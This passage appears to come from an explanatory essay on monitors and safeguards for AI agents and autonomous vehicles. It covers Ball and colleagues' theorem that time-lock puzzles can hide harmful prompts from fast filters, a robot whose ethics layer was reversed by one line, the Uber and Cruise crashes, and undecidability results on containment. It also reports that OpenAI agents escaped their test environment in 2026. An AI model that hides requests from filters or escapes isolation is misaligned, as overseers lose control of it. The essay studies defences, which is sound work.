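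Their proof uses *time-lock puzzles*, a cryptographic method for sealing a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computing. In the original version, opening the message means squaring a number over and over. Each step needs the result of the one before, so more processors don't make it faster. The person who seals the message has a shortcut for computing the final result quickly.

The main theorem says that for any source of varied, harmless prompts, there is some language model, and some source of harmful prompts, for which no much faster filter can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The harmful request is sealed inside text that looks ordinary. The model does enough computing to open it, and the filter doesn't. The theorem rests on several assumptions:

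- Time-lock puzzles exist. Cryptographers have good candidates, but their security rests on unproven assumptions.
- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
- The filter's developers can try out prompts on the model during training, but the filter has no full access to the model's internals when in use.
- The filter has to let nearly all harmless prompts through, since otherwise it could simply reject everything.

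The theorem's proof uses a model that searches its prompts for sealed requests and carries them out, so it doesn't show that any existing model has this weakness. Ball and colleagues admit that such a model may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses that looked artificial have led to real losses, such as the theft of over $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum in 2016. They also prove results for more powerful filters, but those results require the model to cooperate with the attacker through a secret or public key. Letting the filter rewrite prompts doesn't remove the problem in general.

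A further theorem applies to filters that read the model's answers, even those with more computing power than the model, but only where harm is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues point out that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a hard case is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

They conclude that safety "cannot be achieved by designing filters external to the LLM internals", and that an aligned system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement. Jahn and colleagues argue the opposite, that norms should be kept apart from goals. The conclusion is sound as a claim about guarantees, because no fast external filter works for every possible model, but the proof doesn't fully support it as practical advice. A filter that stops 95% of attacks on a real model is still worth having,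 as long as nobody treats it as the only safeguard.

The theorem about prompts is also much less of a problem for a monitor that checks actions. Whatever led the robot to pick up the wine, the bolt only has to detect that the drink is alcoholic and that the guest is a minor. Linear probes fall outside the theorem because they have access to the model's activations, but that doesn't prove a probe would succeed where an external filter fails.

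Ball and colleagues argue that a monitor as capable as the model it checks would itself need to be trustworthy, and that if it were, people could use it for the task and discard the untrusted model. One answer is that a monitor needs fewer powers than an agent. If it can only approve or refuse actions, its mistakes do less damage than those of an equally capable system that can send money.

### One changed line

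People can also turn a monitor against its purpose. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) used two small humanoid robots, one of which stood in for a person. The "person" had to walk to the correct one of two buttons. The other robot was told which button was correct. About once a second, its ethical layer simulated five options, such as pointing to a button or doing nothing, and scored each by where the robot and the "person" would end up.

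Changing the single line that calculated the final score produced three different robots:

| Score | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| The person's outcome | Points out the correct button when the person heads for the wrong one |
| The robot's own outcome | Goes to the correct button itself, whatever the person does |
| *Minus* the person's outcome | Points to the wrong button when the person heads for the correct one |

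To protect someone, a robot must predict what will harm them, and it can use the same predictions to cause harm. Vanderelst and Winfield consider making the robot check its rules against a secure server and disabling it if the check fails. They think this is feasible but unlikely to stop a determined designer or hacker, so they also call for regulation and legislation. The check would still help against accidental changes and an owner's casual edits. It would not help if the approved rules were harmful, and a lost connection could disable a robot mid-task.

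The experiment also gives a reason to limit what a monitor can do. This layer could choose actions and impose them on the robot, so reversing its score made it actively harmful. A reversed monitor that could only block actions would block the juice and allow the wine, but the robot would serve wine to a child only if the object level had already chosen to. But a monitor that can only block actions also can't make the robot rescue someone.

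### The brakes on Uber's test car

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The official account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a modified Volvo, and Uber had deactivated its original collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them.

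Uber's driving system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at about 45 mph (20 metres per second). The car in the earlier braking example, at the same speed on a dry road, needs 50 metres to stop. But the system never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the braking its designers allowed could not prevent it. They had ruled out emergency braking to soften an unavoidable crash and relied on the human operator to step in. The operator was looking down towards her phone and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact.

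According to Fox Business' *Uber Arizona fatality*, Uber told investigators that it disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control to reduce the potential for erratic driving. Needless braking is a real problem, and the designers of Auto GCAS also took needless interventions seriously. They made their monitor intervene later, whereas Uber removed a layer of protection and relied on a person to brake in an emergency.

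The NTSB found that deactivating Volvo's systems removed a layer of redundancy and increased the risk of testing on public roads. After the crash, Uber made those systems available again while its own system was driving. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and said that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid it or make it less severe. It called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. A monitor that refers decisions to a person therefore needs a way to check that the person is paying attention.

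### Protecting the monitor and its principles

The first protection is to give the agent no permission to change the monitor, its rules or its records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that stop and override mechanisms operate outside the agent's reasoning, as privileges of the surrounding system. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing language-model agents, includes scenarios in which an agent finishes a job despite an explicit instruction to stop, often because a deadline is near or the work is almost complete. A stop that is only a message fails in these cases because it depends on the agent obeying, whereas the operating system can suspend the agent's program however the agent responds.

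Stopping one program may not be enough if the agent has passed work to other programs. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) therefore calls for reliably tracking every process that an agent starts or delegates, and for a way to resume work safely after a mistaken interruption. It also suggests letting some automated monitors stop agents, because people may react too slowly. These monitors need protection, since anyone who controls one can halt legitimate work.

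Separate hardware could protect a monitor further. *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor* (Schneier, 2025) describes Guillotine, a proposal to run powerful models under a hypervisor, which is software that isolates other programs from the machine. Because a model might look for weaknesses in the hypervisor or the hardware, the processors, memory, network and storage would be designed together with the software. The proposal also includes physical measures in case the other barriers fail, such as a mechanism that disconnects the network cables. All this would be expensive, and it is supported more by argument than by tests. But software isolation has failed in practice, as when OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment in July 2026.

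None of these barriers stops a person who has permission to change the rules. To guard against misuse of that permission, an organisation can require a second person to approve each change, repeat the tests on sample cases before the change takes effect, and keep a log that the person making the change can't edit. Testing the ethical robot again after its one-line change would have revealed the reversal. Approval and testing delay changes, which matters when a faulty rule is already causing harm, so operators need an emergency procedure that lets them tighten the rules quickly but not loosen them.

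Requiring approval within Uber might not have kept automatic emergency braking on in Tempe, because Uber had designed its test cars to disable it. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment procedures and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing among the factors that contributed to the crash. When the owner of a system has a reason to weaken its monitor, someone outside the organisation needs to learn of the change and have the authority to refuse it.

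## Why do monitors miss failures that nobody anticipated?

A monitor checks only what its designers thought to check and responds only in the ways they chose beforehand, so it can fail even if nobody attacks it, weakens it or switches it off.

### Four gaps in coverage

Designers can leave a gap in any of four places:

- No label exists for what matters. The party bolt has a label for alcohol in drinks but none for alcohol in food, so it can't register that the truffles contain rum.
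- No rule covers the case. The bolt has labels for hot drinks and for small children, but the host never wrote a rule against handing a toddler a cup of scalding tea.
- Each step is allowed but the sequence does harm. An office agent may delete up to ten files at a time without asking. After 200 permitted deletions of ten files each, an archive of 2,000 files is empty.
- The prescribed intervention is wrong in the new situation. The robot has to freeze whenever a guest comes within half a metre. When the kitchen catches fire and the guests run for the door, it freezes in the doorway.

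A missing rule is the easiest to fix, because the host can write one using labels the bolt already has. To add a missing label, the host also needs a new sensor or classifier. In the archive example, the monitor classifies every deletion correctly but doesn't keep a total. In the doorway example, it detects exactly what the host specified, so better detection of nearby guests wouldn't help.

### A robotaxi that pulled over

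On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's January 2024 report includes a technical analysis by the engineering company Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from the report and the analysis and draws the safety lessons that were outside their scope.

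The woman was crossing against the signal when a Nissan driven by a human in the next lane hit her and threw her into the taxi's path. Cruise's software had tracked both her and the Nissan accurately. About two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the paths the software predicted for them were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for a collision between them. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently. It began to brake a quarter of a second before the taxi reached her, because it detected something in the way. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). Cruise says the impact was unavoidable. Koopman, citing Exponent's calculations, says the taxi would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she landed in its lane.

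What happened next depended on how the software classified the collision:

1. The software used its latest tracking data to work out which part of the taxi had hit her. Most of her body was hidden from the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light. They could detect only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, and the software concluded that she was at the side of the taxi.
2. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. The software treated a side collision as less severe, and its response was to pull over out of traffic.
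3. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed. But its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place.
4. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the taxi moved off with the woman underneath and reached 7.7 mph. It stopped again because one wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a fault in the vehicle. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

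Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. As with the car that braked too late on a wet road, the software followed instructions that did not fit the situation. The industry says that pulling over brings a vehicle to a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that this only means a stable stop, not necessarily the lowest possible risk. For someone trapped under the taxi, pulling over was much more dangerous than staying still. Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

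The software sorted impacts into front, rear, left and right. None of these describes a person under the vehicle, and the wrong classification set off the wrong response, which dragged the pedestrian. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them or connected them with the person it had lost track of.

More driving would probably not have revealed the problem beforehand. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covered the software in 950 vehicles, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its vehicles had driven a little over five million miles, which at those rates gives a 5% to 39% chance of at least one such collision. With Cruise's later software update, the taxi would have stayed still in this collision.

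Koopman reports that Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to track a pedestrian through an accident in which one vehicle throws them in front of another, and described the scenario as an "insane hypothetical". Nobody could list every way such an accident might happen, but the designers only had to consider that someone might be under the taxi after a collision, however it happened, and ask whether the taxi should then move.

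Other designers can learn from a failure only if they hear about it. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, found that two of Cruise's crash reports had left out the fact that its driverless car dragged a pedestrian.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If designers can't list every situation, a monitor might still detect that the current one is unusual. *Out-of-distribution detection* looks for inputs unlike the system's training data. A neural network tends to do well on familiar inputs and worse on unfamiliar ones, so rejecting unfamiliar inputs should also remove many of its mistakes.

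Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different task from catching wrong answers. A network can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one, and a safety monitor needs to catch the wrong answers. In one example, they brightened small photographs and measured how accurately a network sorted them into ten classes, such as cats, trucks and ships.

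| Brightness factor | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 1 (original photographs) | 93.7% |
| 2 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 55.2% |
| 4 | 37.9% |

The network's accuracy falls gradually as the photographs get brighter, so there is no obvious point at which they become unfamiliar. Suppose the designers set that point at factor 2, and a perfect detector sorts 10,000 original photographs and 10,000 brightened ones. It accepts all the originals, including 630 that the network gets wrong, and rejects all the brightened ones, including 8,040 that the network gets right. Although the detector separates the two sets without error, it misses about a quarter of the network's mistakes, and four in five of its rejections are needless.

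Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images in 54 tests, pairing 27 sets of these images with two kinds of network. The images showed new classes of object, had changes such as blur, or contained small alterations meant to fool the network. Such a detector is best suited to new classes, because a network is always wrong about an object it has no class for. Yet it missed more than 7% of the network's mistakes in most of the tests with new classes, and it did worse with the other kinds of image. The researchers also compared six real monitors, and the best at detecting unfamiliar images were not always the best at catching mistakes.

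One recommendation is to judge monitors by the network's mistakes that they catch. Another is to build them without the few training images that the network itself gets wrong, which designers usually include. This change requires no extra data, and it raised the share of mistakes that a simple monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in needless rejections.

Research on aircraft that land by camera also draws this distinction. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) likewise treats unfamiliarity as at best a rough guide to a model's errors. It also describes a monitor that checks an object detector's outputs for signs of trouble, such as an object that suddenly changes class or disappears. Such a monitor might have raised an alarm in San Francisco, where a pedestrian disappeared from the tracking data just after a car hit her.

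*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking the network's internal representation instead. Researchers first find the features the network relies on, which might include the edges of the runway. If those features are missing when the network estimates the aircraft's position, the monitor discards the estimate. This could catch a confident but unfounded estimate from an image that looks normal. However, the network could still be wrong when all the features are present.

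Engineers can measure how often a general detector raises false alarms on ordinary data. But they have no representative sample of unforeseen cases, so they can't measure how many of those it catches, as *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out. They can make better estimates for dangers they have listed. In the paper's example, half of a component's uses outside its intended conditions happen because the vehicle has left Germany. If a location check catches 99% of these, it catches 49.5% of all such uses. Engineers can't reliably estimate how many of the rest a general detector would catch.

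Detecting unfamiliar inputs doesn't help with the archive, because deleting ten files is an ordinary request and the agent has already made many like it. A guard model trained on examples of theft and sabotage could also miss the problem. Giving it a written policy lets it apply rules that weren't in its training, but it may still fail to identify which rule was broken. In the ShieldAgent tests, GPT-4o usually failed to do this when it read the whole policy.

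### Can a program recognise every harm?

Mathematics also limits what a monitor can predict. Rice's theorem (1953) concerns properties of what programs do, such as whether they ever print a zero. If some programs have the property and others don't, no program can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether it has the property.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, apply the same reasoning to harm. Their proof has four steps:

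1. Assume that a program called *Harm* can always tell whether any given program will harm people.
2. Take any program T and build a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm only if T eventually finishes, so *Harm*'s verdict on it reveals whether T finishes.
4. Alan Turing had shown that no program can determine this for every T, a result known as the halting problem. *Harm* therefore can't exist.

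"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" concludes that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, because such a machine could run any program. But the paper counts a control strategy as containment only if it stops the machine when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A monitor that is allowed to refuse harmless programs doesn't have to meet the second condition, so it can reject everything it can't prove safe. The theorem doesn't rule out such a monitor, though the monitor may reject a great deal.

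A monitor that checks actions as they happen doesn't need to make the prediction either. In the proof, the harm is a single explicit operation that comes after T finishes. A reference monitor can let T run for any length of time and block that operation when the program attempts it. But the monitor must recognise the operation as harmful, so the problem of missing labels remains.

Another reply is to build only systems that engineers can check. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no method can decide whether an *arbitrary* AI is aligned. They argue that developers can still combine a finite set of operations proven to be aligned into an unlimited number of systems with the same guarantee.

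The 2024 preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* gives a simple example. A judge program checks each output of a model that always finishes running. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a substitute that the judge is known to accept. Every returned output therefore satisfies the judge, whatever the model does. The system takes longer to run, and it may be less accurate because substitutes replace some of the model's answers. The hardest part in practice is writing the judge, and the guarantee doesn't cover any harm that the judge fails to detect.

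The guarantee can also fail when the model becomes part of an agent. A language model always finishes if its developers limit the length of its answers, but an agent that calls the model in a loop may run forever. The judge also assesses one answer at a time, so it could approve each of the 200 deletions in the archive. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole system to stop after a set number of steps. They also want the system to have only about 32 final states, so that specialists can examine each one. They acknowledge that stopping only makes it possible in principle to check whether the system is aligned, and the check could still take far too long.

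Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected restricted programs as a way to control a superintelligence. They argue that a program restricted enough to be verified could not work on problems like epidemics and poverty, which people would want a superintelligence to address. This is a strong objection to restricting the system itself, but a weaker one to restricting the monitor, which can be a small program that checks a few kinds of action even if the system it watches can run any program.

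The theorem rules out a perfect judge of every program, but it gives little indication of how often a particular monitor will miss something. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves observe that people run phone apps every day without any proof that they are safe. The failures in this section also have more ordinary causes. A simple counter would have protected the archive, and nothing in computability theory prevented Cruise's software from recognising the legs in the camera image.

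### When agents take an unexpected route

AI agents exposed similar gaps in 2026, for example when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July. Isolation works only if its designers have closed every way out, including ways they haven't thought of. An agent that tries many approaches to a task is likely to find a way out that they missed, even if nobody intended to test the isolation.

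In September, a configuration error that nobody had planned for let a model onto the live internet, but OpenAI's monitors soon caught the breach. This suggests that it helps to watch for the outcome that matters, such as unexpected internet access, as well as for known ways of reaching it. But this is a single case, and the monitors detected the breach without preventing it.

OpenAI also built new tests from the unexpected failures of its model for long-running tasks. These tests are worthwhile, but like Cruise's software update, they mainly protect against repeats of past failures.

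### Comparing the remedies

Designers have four main ways to protect against what they haven't foreseen. Each works best on different gaps.

| Remedy | Where it helps most | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broader principles | Missing rules | "Don't hand anyone something that could hurt them" | The monitor may interpret them wrongly |
| Sequence-level checks | Harmful sequences | Count all the files an agent has deleted | Someone has to choose what to count |
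| Default refusal | Missing rules and labels | Allow only actions on an approved list | Blocks harmless actions |
| Referral to people | Wrong interventions | Ask remote staff before moving after a collision | Takes time, and waiting may be dangerous |

A principle covers more cases when it describes the harm instead of the ways it might happen. Koopman suggests that after a collision, a vehicle should not move until the position of every vulnerable person nearby is known, including anyone who may be underneath. This principle would apply whether a Nissan threw the person there or they fell off a bicycle, and it makes the vehicle wait when information is missing. It still depends on perception, because software that assigned high confidence to a wrong position for the woman would have allowed the taxi to move.

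A sequence-level check on the archive could have the monitor ask the owner after every 50 deleted files. The agent could delete at most 2.5% of the archive before the owner was consulted. But if the count started again each day, the agent could empty the archive in 40 days without the monitor ever asking. The check also interrupts legitimate work. If an agent were clearing out 500 temporary files, the monitor would ask nine times, unless the owner could approve the whole batch at once. A guard model that reads the agent's whole record removes the need to choose what to count, but it may react too late.

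A monitor that refuses by default allows only actions on an approved list. It will block an unforeseen harmful action unless that action looks like something on the list, but it will also block harmless actions that nobody thought to approve. If a task takes 20 harmless steps, and each step independently has a 95% chance of being on the list, the agent would complete only 36% of such tasks without a refusal. With a 99% chance per step, it would complete 82%. The household robot that could pour water only on listed objects had the same problem on a small scale.

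Refusing to act can also cause harm, as when the robot freezes in the doorway. Before the San Francisco crash, Cruise's taxis had blocked traffic and obstructed emergency services. Koopman suggests that criticism of these incidents may have encouraged the company to make its vehicles clear the road quickly after a collision. A rule that vehicles must stay still whenever they are uncertain would have protected the woman, but it would leave more vehicles stopped in front of fire engines.

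A monitor can refer a case to a person, who can recognise a situation that has no label, but this only helps if the system waits for an answer. After a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian, remote staff connected to it within five seconds and could see and hear what was happening, but the taxi had started to move 1.83 seconds after the impact, dragging the pedestrian. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for the staff's confirmation would have avoided the dragging. Waiting is a good default for a vehicle stopped at the side of a city street, but not for one on a railway crossing. People also stop paying attention if a monitor consults them too often, so someone who has approved 150 deletions may approve the next 50 without looking.

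Designers can also make some actions reversible, which protects against mistakes that nobody predicted. If the agent's deletions moved files to a bin for 30 days, the owner could restore the archive even if every check had missed the problem. A payment can sometimes wait an hour before it leaves the account. Nobody can undo an injury, so a machine that can hurt people needs the more cautious checks despite their drawbacks.
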